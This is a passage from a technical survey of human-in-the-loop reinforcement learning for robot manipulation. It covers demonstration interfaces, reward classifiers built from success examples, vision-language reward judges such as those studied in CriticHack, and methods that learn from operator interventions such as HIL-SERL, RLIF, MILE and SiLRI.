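*How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compared hand guidance with teleoperation using a VR controller or a 3D mouse. The 12 participants needed less practice to feel confident with hand guidance, and rated it less mentally demanding and less frustrating. But most said they would choose teleoperation to collect data on a large scale. Hand guidance was the most physically tiring method, and each recording needed a second pass.

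After an operator guides the arm by hand, the robot has to repeat the motion by itself while the computer records the commands and images that a learner needs. Hand guidance records where the arm went but not the commands that would take it there, and the operator's hands may also block the cameras.

Replay is least reliable when the task involves pressing. A robot pushes on a surface by aiming for a point beyond it, but a hand-guided recording contains only the point where the arm stopped. When Li and colleagues' robot replayed the motion of pressing a hand-sanitiser pump, the first pass failed, and a second pass with adjusted commands made the movements jerky. Policies that learned from hand guidance did best at opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but did less well at pressing the pump. Seating a memory card also ends with a press, so it could pose the same problem.

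For robot hands with many joints, operators can guide the arm and control the fingers separately. With DexDirect, the operator moves the arm by a handle with one hand, while a webcam tracks the other hand and the robot's fingers copy it. Ten people tried it on five tasks, along with TeleDex, which tracks a smartphone, and AnyTeleop, which tracks the operator's arm and hand by camera. Overall workload averaged 2.01 for DexDirect, 3.08 for TeleDex and 3.81 for AnyTeleop. In a total of 110 minutes per system, participants recorded 481 successful demonstrations with DexDirect, 151 with TeleDex and 28 with AnyTeleop. However, DexDirect's operator must stand beside the robot and use both hands to control one arm.

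The best remote device depends on the motion. Aoki and Itadera (2026), in *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces*, asked 23 people to push buttons and turn knobs with a robot arm. They pushed more buttons with a VR controller, which the gripper follows directly. They turned more knobs with a 3D mouse, because a small, steady twist keeps the gripper rotating, whereas the VR controller required large or repeated turns of the wrist. For the buttons, overall workload was similar with both devices, but the VR controller was more tiring and the 3D mouse more frustrating.

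Guiding a robot by hand isn't always the best way to demonstrate a task. In *Comparative Analysis of Programming by Demonstration Methods*, Maric, Zoric and colleagues (2024) had 24 people draw a pattern by guiding a robot arm and by using a hand-held marker that cameras tracked. Drawing with the marker was about eight times as fast, involved half the workload and produced straighter lines. People already know how to use a pen, and moving a heavy arm along a line is awkward. But a recording of the marker's movement contains no robot commands, so engineers have to convert it into motions that the arm can make.

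The preference for teleoperation on large jobs matters less in RL, which often needs only 20 to 30 demonstrations. At the rates in the table, recording 20 usable demonstrations of cable wrapping would take about 14 minutes by hand guidance and 41 by joystick, excluding setup and the second pass. But an operator who will also correct the robot during practice needs a remote device anyway. Luo and colleagues used a 3D mouse for both demonstrations and corrections.

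### Demonstration quality and novice teachers

A short recording of demonstrations can take many failed attempts to produce. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), an operator with occasional VR experience demonstrated a task on a simulated copy of a robot. Only 10 of 230 attempts met the standard of reaching the goal within five seconds without touching a wall or obstacle. Less than a minute of accepted motion took 35 minutes to collect, and the operator rated the effort at 90 out of 100.

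The same operator recorded a second set of demonstrations that avoided collisions but never reached the goal. This set took much less work, with fewer attempts and less time, and policies retrained with either set succeeded in 83% to 100% of tests on average. Like the guide policies of Uchendu and colleagues, a partial demonstration can bring the robot close enough to find the rest itself, although the robot's first success still depends on chance.

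Novices usually understand the task but struggle to perform it through a robot. Vanc and colleagues saw slipping grasps, poorly aligned probes, cables with too few loops, and recordings that ended before the object was in its bowl. About 4% of demonstrations were unsafe to replay repeatedly. People who seemed to plan the whole motion in advance produced smoother recordings that replayed more reliably, and second attempts were usually better. A short rehearsal may therefore help more than an extra recording.

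How much an error in a demonstration matters depends on the learning method. A cloned policy copies a pause or detour, but RL can learn to leave it out. Forgetting the final placement is more serious for RL with a sparse reward, because the recording then contains no success. Ball and colleagues trained simulated robots to get through mazes using only imperfect recordings, none from an expert. Their method, RLPD, solved all six versions by combining useful parts of different attempts.

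Li and colleagues looked at two aspects of demonstration quality, how consistently people act in similar states and how many different states they cover. Hand guidance gave more consistent actions, except at the sanitiser pump, and teleoperation covered more states. Mixing a little hand-guided data with more from the VR controller raised success by 20% on average over data from a single device. On the glass, 100 mixed demonstrations gave 75% success and 100 hand-guided ones gave 70%, a difference of one trial in 20. All these policies learned from one well-practised person. Li and colleagues left the novices' recordings out of their quality analysis because they were too noisy, so the study doesn't show how well a robot would learn from novices.

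Researchers can also increase coverage on purpose. Rajeswaran and colleagues added small random movements to the robot hand's joints while people demonstrated, so that the recordings included slight errors and people's responses to them.

### Whether more demonstrations can replace other help

Demonstrations can replace some of an engineer's work. In the DAPG experiments, they made shaped rewards unnecessary and shortened training. They are less able to replace help during practice, because a competent operator rarely gets into the situations that a half-trained robot creates. From another hundred recordings of the same smooth insertion, a robot would learn little about handling a card that has tilted in the gripper.

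Iavorskaia and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the operator's time. Averaged over five tasks, policies that only imitated demonstrations succeeded in 45% of trials with 20 demonstrations and 79% with 100. Starting from 20 demonstrations and adding practice with corrections raised the success rate to 97%. For the three-camera cable task, 80 more demonstrations would take about 48 minutes, and the resulting policy succeeded in 92% of trials. Ten minutes of practice with corrections achieved the same rate. On the vent lid task, ten minutes of practice gave only 50%, compared with 80% from 100 demonstrations, though the robot reached 100% within its 45-minute limit.

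A residual RL method that started with 100 demonstrations and then practiced without any corrections never exceeded 4% on any of the five tasks. The advantage of corrections seems to come from where they happen, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections were further from optimal than their demonstrations. Fewer demonstrations may be enough if something other than a person can guide practice. With one demonstration and automatic corrections, Liu et al.'s AutoSERL trained at least as quickly on five of six tasks as HIL-SERL did with 20 demonstrations and a human supervisor.

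## Posed examples of the finished task

Someone who can't steer a robot arm well enough to insert a memory card can still push the card in by hand and photograph it. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, point out that people can supply such examples even for tasks they don't know how to solve with the robot. A person may have two hands where the robot has one gripper, or may find suitable pictures on the internet. The difficulty is turning the pictures into a reward that the robot can earn only by completing the task.

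### From photographs to a reward

The usual method is to train a reward classifier on images of the finished and unfinished task, so that it estimates p(success | s), the probability that state s is a success. The robot then receives this reward at each step:

r(s) = log p(success | s)

The reward is −6.9 for a state with a success probability of 0.001, −2.3 for one with 0.1 and −0.1 for one with 0.9. The estimated probability often rises gradually as the robot nears the goal, so this reward, unlike a sparse one, can guide a robot that has not yet succeeded.

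*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) gave the idea a theoretical basis with a method called VICE. The robot maximises the probability that an event, such as the card being in its slot, happens at some point, rather than a sum of hand-written rewards. Samples of the goal state are enough to define the event, so nobody has to demonstrate the task.

A classifier can also represent a goal with several acceptable versions. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, taught an arm to put a book into any free slot on a shelf, using photographs of books in different slots. The robot usually chose the nearest slot. With a single goal photograph, it would have headed for the same slot from every starting point.

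Neural network classifiers tend to switch abruptly from predicting failure to predicting success, which makes the reward nearly sparse again. Singh and colleagues smoothed the transition with *mixup*, which blends pairs of training images and their labels. For example, a blend of 70% success image and 30% failure image gets the label 0.7. Mixup greatly improved performance on two of three simulated tasks and slightly reduced it on the third.

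### How a robot fools its classifier

A classifier is reliable only on images similar to those it learned from, and RL drives the robot towards whatever the classifier scores highest, even when that score is wrong. Suppose every success photograph of the memory card shows the gripper low over the board and every failure photograph shows it high. The classifier may learn to detect a low gripper, and the robot can then get the full reward by lowering the card beside the slot. To prevent this, the operator would need to collect failure images in advance from everywhere the robot might go.

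When Singh and colleagues trained a real robot using a plain classifier as the reward, the robot failed every trial on all three tasks. Their own method, VICE-RAQ, makes two changes to fix this.

One fix, taken from VICE, is to treat the robot's own states as failures. The computer keeps retraining the classifier during practice, with the operator's photographs as positive examples and the states in the practice buffer as negative ones. If the policy learns to score well by lowering the gripper without finishing the task, images of low grippers soon fill the negative set and the score falls. Real successes enter the negative set too, but they also match the operator's photographs, so the classifier can't reject them as easily as it rejects false successes.

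VICE gives the classifier a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s) / (exp f(s) + π(a | s))

D is the estimated probability that a state and action came from the success examples rather than from the robot's practice. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and f is the learned score used as the reward. Once training converges, f equals the log probability of success. Photographs contain no actions, so Singh and colleagues use the current policy to choose an action for each one. They also reuse old practice data, whereas the original VICE needed millions of steps and fresh data from every new version of the policy.

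The other fix is to ask the operator. VICE alone may need thousands of success examples. To reduce that number, VICE-RAQ regularly shows the operator an image of the state with the highest score since the last question and asks whether the task is done. If the operator says yes, VICE-RAQ adds the image to the success examples. Otherwise nothing changes, because the state is already in the negative set.

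Singh and colleagues found that asking about the states the classifier scores highest worked better than the common alternative of asking about the states it is least sure of. A high-scoring state is either a real success, which makes a useful new example, or a classifier error that the policy is about to exploit. Training gives the policy little incentive to visit states with middling scores.

The method was tested on a robot arm that received only small camera images, with no readings of its own joint positions. The operator supplied 80 photographs of each finished task. The table gives success rates over 10 trials for the full method and for each repair used alone.

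| Task | Yes-or-no questions | Robot time | VICE-RAQ | Questions only | Own states as failures only | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Either repair alone was enough for the cloth task, but the other two tasks needed both. A policy that succeeds 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten trials, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a policy is perfect. Simulations with five training runs per method support the ranking, though. In those simulations, VICE-RAQ also beat a sparse reward that was always correct. Training with the sparse reward failed in almost every run of the door-opening task, so the learned reward must have helped partly by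 guiding the search.

The operator labelled at most 0.4% of the states the robot visited. Each label took only a moment, but a request came every two to five minutes, so the operator had to stay available.

### Guidance far from the goal

A classifier that is hard to fool may give the robot no guidance. In a maze, for example, it can separate the success examples from the robot's own states by rating everything outside the goal at nearly zero. The robot then has no reason to prefer one corridor to another.

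Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, address this by leaving some doubt about unfamiliar states. In principle, they train the classifier twice for each state s, once with s labelled a success and once with s labelled a failure. The reward is

r(s) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀)

where p₁ is the first classifier's probability of success in s and p₀ is the second's probability of failure. If the robot has often been in similar states without success, the first classifier struggles to fit its odd label and the reward is low. If s is unlike anything in the data, both classifiers fit their labels easily and the reward is about one half.

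When the classifier treats every state separately, the formula reduces to (G + 1) / (N + G + 2), where G is the number of times the state appears among the success examples and N is the number of times the robot has visited it. A state that isn't among the examples has a reward of 1/2 before the first visit, 1/10 after eight visits and 1/100 after 98. The robot therefore tries new states, but the reward for returning to them fades. Because a neural network generalises, states that resemble the success examples keep a higher reward, which steers exploration towards the goal.

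Training two networks for every state would take far too long, so Li and colleagues train one network in advance that can adapt to either label in a single small update. Their method, MURAL, learned more efficiently than VICE in simulations of mazes, robot arms, a walking robot and a robot hand. They did not test it on real hardware.

### Learning from examples without a separate reward

Eysenbach and colleagues dispense with the separate reward. Their method, recursive classification of examples (RCE), trains a classifier C(s, a) to predict whether action a in state s will lead to success later on. The ratio C / (1 − C) estimates the discounted probability of future success and replaces the critic's value. Training repeats these steps:

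1. Take a success example, let the policy choose an action there, and train C towards 1, with weight 1 − γ.
2. Take a practised step from s to s′, let the policy choose an action a′ in s′, and calculate w = C(s′, a′) / (1 − C(s′, a′)).
3. Train C(s, a) towards γw / (1 + γw), with weight 1 + γw.
4. Shift the policy towards actions with a higher C.

Suppose γ is 0.97 and immediate success is certain from s′, so w is 1. The target for the step before is 0.97/1.97, or about 0.49, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.97. One step earlier, the ratio is 0.94. The same values spread backwards through the critic for the memory card, but here they start from the success examples instead of a reward.

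On all seven simulated manipulation tasks, RCE outperformed methods that first learn a reward, using 200 success examples per task. It learned to pick up a hammer and knock in a nail, a task on which no other method made progress. The robot did not have to work from images in these tasks. With images, RCE learned to reach for objects of unfamiliar sizes and to clear an object off a table, but it struggled with the harder tasks, as did every method in the comparison. That is a serious limitation for real robots, which usually depend on cameras. RCE also fails if it receives whole demonstrations, presumably because every state along the way then counts as finished.

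Success examples are ambiguous too, because their frequency depends on the person's habits. Eysenbach and colleagues imagine someone who tidies objects mostly onto a shelf at eye level, while the robot works mostly near the floor. The robot could rate the high shelf as a better place, even though that shelf is much harder for the robot to reach. They propose, as one solution, assuming the worst case for how the examples arose. The robot then has to reach many of the examples, not just the easiest, so it can still succeed if some are wrong.

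### A fixed classifier in practice

HIL-SERL uses a simpler method, training the classifier before practice begins on 200 success and 1,000 failure images that the operator collects by teleoperation. Ten runs of ten seconds each would provide about that many images. The classifier's yes-or-no output then serves as a sparse reward. Luo and colleagues report that the classifier generally exceeds 95% accuracy on test images.

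If errors were independent, 95% accuracy on failure images would be far too low, because the classifier would produce at least one false success in 99.4% of failed 100-step episodes. Even an error rate of 0.1% would produce at least one in almost 10% of them. In practice, errors tend to cluster in particular situations, such as a card resting on top of its slot, so a few extra images of those situations can remove many errors.

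HIL-SERL's method resembles the plain classifier approach that failed in every trial in 2019, yet Luo and colleagues trained policies that succeeded in every trial on nearly all their tasks. Cropping the images to the relevant area and collecting many examples of failure close to the goal probably helped. Demonstrations and corrections probably helped too, by keeping the robot near the intended motion, where the classifier has plenty of training examples and the robot is less likely to find a way to fool it.

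### Key positions of the arm

A posed example can also show an intermediate stage of the task. In keyframe teaching, the operator moves the arm by hand to a key position, tells the robot to record it and goes on to the next. The software joins the recorded positions with a smooth curve and does not use the movement between them.

In *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012) compared teaching a robot through a series of posed positions, called keyframes, with recording the whole motion. They asked 34 students with no experience of robotics to teach a humanoid robot by both methods. A keyframe demonstration took 34 seconds on average and used about seven positions, while a continuous one took 19 seconds. On tasks with a definite goal, such as passing a block through a hole or closing a box, 9 students fully succeeded with keyframes and 16 with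 continuous recordings.

Many students forgot to record the positions that would take the arm around an obstacle and added them only after seeing the robot hit it. They also tended to practise less before using keyframes, which may have contributed to the lower success rate.

Keyframes are easier to correct than a continuous recording, because the teacher can step through them and change one at a time. Of the 22 students who tried this, 10 fully succeeded, and 14 did when they started from a ready-made skill that was slightly wrong. These tests came last, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but fixing a rough attempt seems easier for a novice than teaching from scratch. Keyframes also suited gestures such as a salute. Two professional animators tended to rate the keyframe versions higher than the continuous ones, partly because people find it hard to move a seven-jointed arm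 smoothly.

The robot in this study replayed what it had learned and did not practise using RL. Key positions can also help RL. Akgun and colleagues cite earlier work that used them to restrict the states a robot explores.

### What a finished state leaves out

A photograph of a seated memory card looks the same whether the robot pressed gently or almost cracked the board. A card that is a fraction of a millimetre short may also look fully inserted. Photographs of a finished task don't show the order of the steps either, such as whether one edge of the vent lid went in before the other.

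A posed example of the finished task also leaves out the route and speed. Keyframes include part of the route, but only where the teacher remembers to record it, and they include no timing. Some of Akgun and colleagues' students tried to slow the arm down by recording many nearly identical positions, and several asked for a speed command.

Engineers have to supply the missing requirements in other ways. For tasks with contact, Luo and colleagues use a controller that keeps exploratory movements safe. For grasping tasks, they subtract a small amount of reward for each gripper action to discourage the robot from opening and closing its gripper unnecessarily.

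Another option is to take the motion from demonstrations and use examples of the finished task only to define the goal more precisely. *CORE* (Sheng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) takes these examples from 50 videos of people doing each task, with no record of robot actions. An encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, learns to give similar numbers to finished states of the same task and different ones to everything else. The computer groups the finished states, averages the largest groups into one *goal prototype*, and feeds this prototype to an imitation policy along with the encoded current state.

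Across five real tasks with 20 trials each, the prototype raised the average success rate from 69% to 85% for one type of policy and from 65% to 82% for another. With a written description of the goal, the rates were 67% and 68%, respectively. Policies without the prototype often stopped just short of fully opening or closing a drawer, a detail that a phrase such as "close the drawer" leaves vague.

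The finished states did not achieve this alone, since each policy still learned from 100 robot demonstrations per task and the encoder needed the rest of each video to learn how far a state was from completion. When Sheng and colleagues removed the parts of training that predict progress and completion, success on difficult simulated tasks fell from 71.7% to 63.4%, slightly below the 64.2% of a policy with no prototype. The number of finished states in the prototype mattered much less, as using just one picked at random gave 70.5%.

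### Vision-language models as judges

The classifiers in VICE-RAQ and HIL-SERL need new images for every task. A vision-language model, a large pretrained network that takes both images and text, could instead judge success on a new task from a written instruction. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes how researchers first trained these models to detect success and later also to estimate progress. The paper itself returns to success detection and uses an existing model without further training. *Large Reward Models* (2026) uses vision-language models to generate rewards while a real robot improves its policy. *RoboJev* (2026) provides an openly available success detector, which its developers have not yet tested in policy training.

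In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) used an older, more laborious way to score progress. People drew a curve of the robot's progress while scrolling through a video, which let one person label hundreds of frames a minute. The researchers then trained a network to predict the curves. Early policies often exploited "delusions", or high predicted rewards for unwanted behaviour, and people usually had to label new videos over two or three rounds to remove them.

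In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) compared rewards for progress with rewards for success alone in simulation. Policies trained with a model that scored whole episodes from 1 to 5 did almost as well as those trained with the true reward, while policies trained with a model that only separated success from failure did much worse. They then tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 episodes from real robots, and none did well on every kind of task.

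Existing robot recordings contain few failures to train a judge on, so Lee and colleagues created some by pairing videos of successes with the wrong instruction or cutting them off before the end. Two models trained on this data ranked first and fourth of the 22 models tested, ahead of much larger ones. A real robot did better when trained on scores from one of the two, RoboReward-8B, than on scores from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but it did best with rewards from a person.

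More accurate judges generally produced better policies in Lee and colleagues' simulations, with a correlation of 0.83. But average accuracy can hide a specific weakness, as *CriticHack* (2026) showed. Luo, Xu and colleagues, a different group from the one behind HIL-SERL, trained a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers, using rewards from a judge called Robometer. Success rose 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that failed by opening the wrong drawer rose 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of the drawer, success rose 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures only 1.6. RoboReward-8B had the same problem as Robometer.

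On a real arm, training with Robometer raised the success rate from 10.8% to 17.5%, but also raised the rate of wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%. Monitoring only the success rate would have shown only the improvement. Robometer would also have passed an accuracy test, since it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer one, it did so only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

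The explanation lies in how RL with a limit on policy change reweights behaviour. If π₀(τ) is the initial probability of an attempt τ and r(τ) is its score, the ideal new probability is proportional to

π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β)

where a smaller β means stronger optimisation. At first, any outcome that scores above the average of the attempts it can replace becomes more common. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts, because most failures achieved little and scored low. If every attempt scored the average for its outcome and β were 0.5, success would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Both grow at the expense of the low-scoring failures, even though the judge ranks success higher.

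This suggests a test to run before training. The operator runs the initial policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and has the judge score them all. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they can replace, training will probably make them more common. *CriticHack* examined nine cases, and the test gave the right answer in all of them, seven of them before training. In one, the robot had to stack a red cube with a similar decoy nearby, and training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%, as predicted.

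Their repair needs no labels, but it does need a simulator. After each attempt, the computer puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, redraws the images and has the judge score the new ones, so opening the wrong drawer earns no reward. On the real arm, policies trained in simulation with this reward opened the wrong drawer and failed in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. The two sets of policies succeeded about equally often.

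A robot that trains only on real hardware can't redraw the scene in this way, but the test is still possible if a person labels the videos. The test used 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, whereas labelling every attempt in a single training run would have meant watching 5,040.

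## Interventions while the robot practises

If a memory card tilts in the gripper and the robot keeps pressing on it, a watching operator can take over, lift and straighten the card, and hand control back. This gives the robot data on how to recover from the state in which its policy failed. What the robot learns depends on how well the operator acted and how the algorithm treats the takeover.

### The HIL-SERL loop

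HIL-SERL runs two programs at once. One moves the robot according to the latest policy and records what happens. The other trains the critic and the policy with RLPD and sends back an updated policy at intervals. Luo and colleagues' operator holds a 3D mouse and can take over at any step, several times in one episode if necessary. Each step of practice goes as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action.
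2. If the operator is steering, the robot carries out the operator's action instead.
3. The program saves the step in the practice buffer, with a reward from the reward classifier.
4. If the operator controlled the step, the program also saves a copy in the demonstration buffer.

Because RLPD samples the two buffers equally, the extra copy means that corrections are sampled more often. Suppose the operator controlled 4,000 of the memory-card robot's 32,000 practice steps. The demonstration buffer would grow from about 2,000 steps to 6,000, and the computer would draw each corrected step about six times as often as each of the policy's own. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* identifies this heavier sampling as a key reason such methods work, since successes are scarce early in training and most of them come from people.

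HIL-SERL doesn't train the policy to copy demonstrations or corrections, so the robot can drop the operator's way of straightening the card if it finds a quicker one. An earlier method, HG-DAgger, uses the same kind of takeover but trains the policy to imitate it, so the robot also learns any hesitation in the operator's correction.

### What the corrections add

Luo and colleagues tested versions of their system that received less human help on three tasks. In the dashboard task, two arms had to grip a panel, lift and turn it, and push several pins into their holes at the same time. In the flipping task, the robot had to flip an object in a pan by tossing it. The table gives success rates over 100 trials.

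| Human help | Memory card | Car dashboard | Object flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no interventions | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Full method, normally with 20 to 30 demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The version without interventions failed on the dashboard even though it had up to ten times the usual number of demonstrations. On the two assembly tasks, extra demonstrations could not replace interventions. No version had interventions alone, so the experiment does not show whether they could replace the initial demonstrations.

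Flipping needed no corrections because it is mostly a single practised movement. Luo and colleagues describe interventions as difficult and undesirable both in this task and in whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. The whip bends and moves so fast that the tower may already have fallen by the time an operator sees a bad strike. The robot learned only from 30 demonstrations and the results of its own strikes, and it succeeded in all 100 test trials after an hour and a quarter of training.

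### How the operator's share falls

During HIL-SERL training, the intervention rate fell steadily and eventually reached 0%. Early in training, the operator took over for long stretches to demonstrate how to finish the task from various positions. Later, a brief correction was enough.

Part of this decline is built into the procedure, because Luo and colleagues have the operator gradually help less as the policy improves. A rising success rate during training can also mislead if it includes attempts that the operator rescued. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* counts an episode as a success only if nobody helped. For HIL-SERL, the final test is better evidence because the policies worked alone.

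### Why long rescues inflate the critic's estimates

Luo and colleagues' warning against repeated long takeovers that end in success follows from the way value spreads back from the reward to earlier actions. Suppose the policy jams the card against the edge of the slot. The operator takes over five steps later and gets the card in after another 30 steps. With a discount factor of 0.97, the operator's first action has a value of about 0.41. If value keeps spreading back past the takeover, the action that jammed the card gets a value of about 0.35, even though the policy would have stayed stuck and earned no reward without the operator.

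The critic can't easily detect the mistake. Its target for the last step before the takeover depends on the value of the action the policy would take next, which the robot never tried because the operator stepped in. The only recorded action in that state is the operator's, which led to success, so the critic can assign a similar value to the policy's action without any data contradicting it. If the operator always steps in at this point, the robot never collects the data that would contradict this estimate. A short correction does less harm because the robot soon has to continue by itself, so the outcome depends more on its own actions.

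Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, try to remove the undeserved credit with a method called PACT. They first train a small network on 20 demonstrations to estimate how far a task has progressed, on the assumption that progress in a demonstration is steady. In each episode that succeeded after a takeover, the computer looks for a stretch before the takeover in which estimated progress fell. It then lowers the critic's targets there:

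corrected target = y − w × max(Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, operator's action), 0)

Here y is the usual target, s is the state at the takeover, and w rises to 1 towards the end of the bad stretch. If the critic rates the policy's action at 0.5 and the operator's at 0.4, the computer subtracts up to 0.1. PACT also trains the policy towards the operator's action and away from the rejected one.

On five real tasks, average success rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT. The intervention rate fell from 47.1% to 32.3%, and training time from 81 to 63 minutes. The biggest gain was on an assembly task, where success rose from 10.0% to 62.5%. The formula makes a correction only when the critic's value for the policy's action is higher than its value for the operator's. If the policy's action is valued at 0.39 and the operator's at 0.41, nothing changes, even though both values may be far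 too high for a robot working alone. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the pull towards the operator's actions.

HIL-SERL scored 58% in this comparison, although it had succeeded in every trial on nearly all of Luo and colleagues' tasks. The robot, tasks and supervision were different, so its results evidently depend a good deal on the setting.

### What a learner can infer from a takeover

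When the operator lifts and straightens the tilted card, the robot can learn that lifting is a good action in that state. The takeover also suggests that pressing the card beforehand was a mistake, and that the approach to the slot, which the operator watched without stepping in, was acceptable. Researchers have built methods on each of these inferences.

RLIF, published by Jianlan Luo, Perry Dong and others in 2023, penalises the robot for operator takeovers. Korkmaz and Bıyık's *MILE* describes the rule as a negative reward in states where the operator intervenes and zero everywhere else, while Teegavarapu and colleagues describe the penalty as falling on the states just before the takeover. Either way, discounting makes the penalty count most against recent actions. With a penalty of −1 and a discount factor of 0.97, an action five steps before the penalty has a value of −0.86 and one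 50 steps before it has −0.22.

This rule needs no reward classifier and no photographs of the finished task. But it trains the robot to avoid takeovers rather than to insert the card. A robot that hovers above the slot earns the maximum reward of zero unless the operator also steps in when it makes no progress. The operator's standards for stepping in therefore limit how well the finished policy performs the task.

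*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) describes a method, Expert Intervention Learning, that also learns from the periods when the operator does not intervene. It assumes that whatever the robot does without interruption is good enough. A takeover marks the current state as bad, and the operator's actions show a near-optimal way back to a good one. The method turns these judgements into constraints on the learned values, which in effect separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour.

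Spencer and colleagues argue that a robot must ask an expert in every situation to learn the best action in every situation, but needs far less help to learn behaviour that is good enough. In their driving experiments, a robot learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, which took about one minute to collect. They also thought it important that the operator could choose when to intervene. In older methods, drivers had to give the right steering command while the learner controlled the car. Because they couldn't feel the effects of their own commands, they reacted late and overcorrected.

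A lack of intervention is a weak sign of approval, though. Operators may let a slow, clumsy approach continue as well as an excellent one, and a tired operator may miss an error.

Korkmaz and Bıyık make the inference more gradual by modelling the decision to intervene. They point out that someone watching a household robot reach towards a jar on the edge of a counter would probably step in if the jar were glass, but might let the robot carry on if it were plastic. The person also has to act on a guess about the robot's next move, because the robot doesn't announce it. Their model gives the probability of a takeover in state s as

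p = Φ(Q(s, operator's action) − Q(s, robot's expected action) − c)

where Φ converts a number into a probability using the normal distribution and c is the effort of intervening. If the operator's action is worth 2 more than the expected one and c is 1, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%. If reaching the controls is more trouble and c is 3, it falls to 16%.

MILE trains the policy together with a second network that predicts what the operator expects the robot to do. They are trained to predict when the operator takes over and which actions the operator then chooses. If the model predicts a takeover and none comes, training shifts the policy towards the action that the operator presumably expected and accepted. MILE needs no task reward because it assumes that people choose better actions exponentially more often. Under this assumption, differences in value between actions equal differences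 in the logarithms of their probabilities, which the policy already provides.

After 15 episodes on each of four simulated tasks, MILE did at least as well as all five alternatives, including HG-DAgger and RLIF. With repeated rounds of training on drawer opening and peg insertion, it matched the simulated expert within ten episodes and then outperformed it. However, these experiments favour MILE because the simulated people decided when to intervene using the formula that MILE assumes.

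People seem to decide when to intervene differently from the way MILE's formula predicts. Teegavarapu and colleagues' eight participants tended to step in once the robot's progress had stalled. Over about 200,000 recorded steps, the gap in value between the robot's current action and the best available one was nearly the same whether or not the person took over, although the formula predicts a larger gap before a takeover.

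A takeover is therefore evidence that a stretch of behaviour went badly, though the last action before it may have been no worse than usual. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that steps in when progress stalls, and it produced the same ranking of six learning algorithms as real people did. A simulated supervisor that reacted to individual bad actions matched the human results less closely. These findings are encouraging but limited support for this reading of takeovers, because only six algorithms were ranked.

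### Operators who act inconsistently

Even a skilled person handles some parts of a task better than others. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, published in December 2025, analyses 20 recordings of people picking up a decorative Chinese knot and hanging it on a small hook. People picked up the knot in much the same way each time, but their actions varied widely at the hook, where the soft knot swung about. The paper's method, SiLRI, imitates people where their actions are consistent and relies on the critic where they vary.

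SiLRI trains an extra network on the demonstrations and corrections. For each state s, this network predicts the operator's average action β(s) and its standard deviation σ(s), which measures how much people vary. The policy π then minimises

[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1)

The first term favours actions with high critic values, and the second penalises distance from the operator's average action. The weight λ(s) varies by state. Imitation has 75% of the total weight at λ = 3 and 23% at λ = 0.3.

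Another network learns λ, the imitation weight, by comparing the squared distance between the policy's action and the operator's with a tolerance of 6σ + 0.1. λ rises when the squared distance exceeds the tolerance and otherwise falls towards zero. For example, if the squared distance is 0.4 and σ is 0.02, the tolerance is 0.22, so λ rises and pulls the policy towards the operator's action. If σ is 0.1, the tolerance is 0.7, so λ falls and the critic has more influence on the policy. In a cabinet-opening task, the average λ quickly rose above 1 and later settled around 0.3, so the robot learned mostly by imitation at first and mostly by RL later.

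The experiments covered eight tasks on two types of robot arm. Objects moved by up to 30 cm along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the gripper could rotate freely. This gave the robot much more to explore than in HIL-SERL's original tests. Every method started with 20 demonstrations, and the same operator supervised every method on a given task.

SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, saving 18 minutes. It opened the cabinet with about 90% success after 15 minutes. HG-DAgger was often better for the first ten minutes, because imitation helps a robot learn quickly at first in a large workspace, but it later fell behind. On the knot task, HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated, while SiLRI reached a stable 100% after an hour.

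The researchers then tested four of the finished policies with and without disturbances. They moved the bin while the gripper approached its lid, for example, or shifted the knot just before the robot grasped it. Each percentage in the table comes from 15 trials. ConRFT fine-tunes a VLA model with both imitation and RL.

| Task | Condition | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
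| Close a bin | Undisturbed | 93% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| | Disturbed | 7% | 33% | 47% | 93% |
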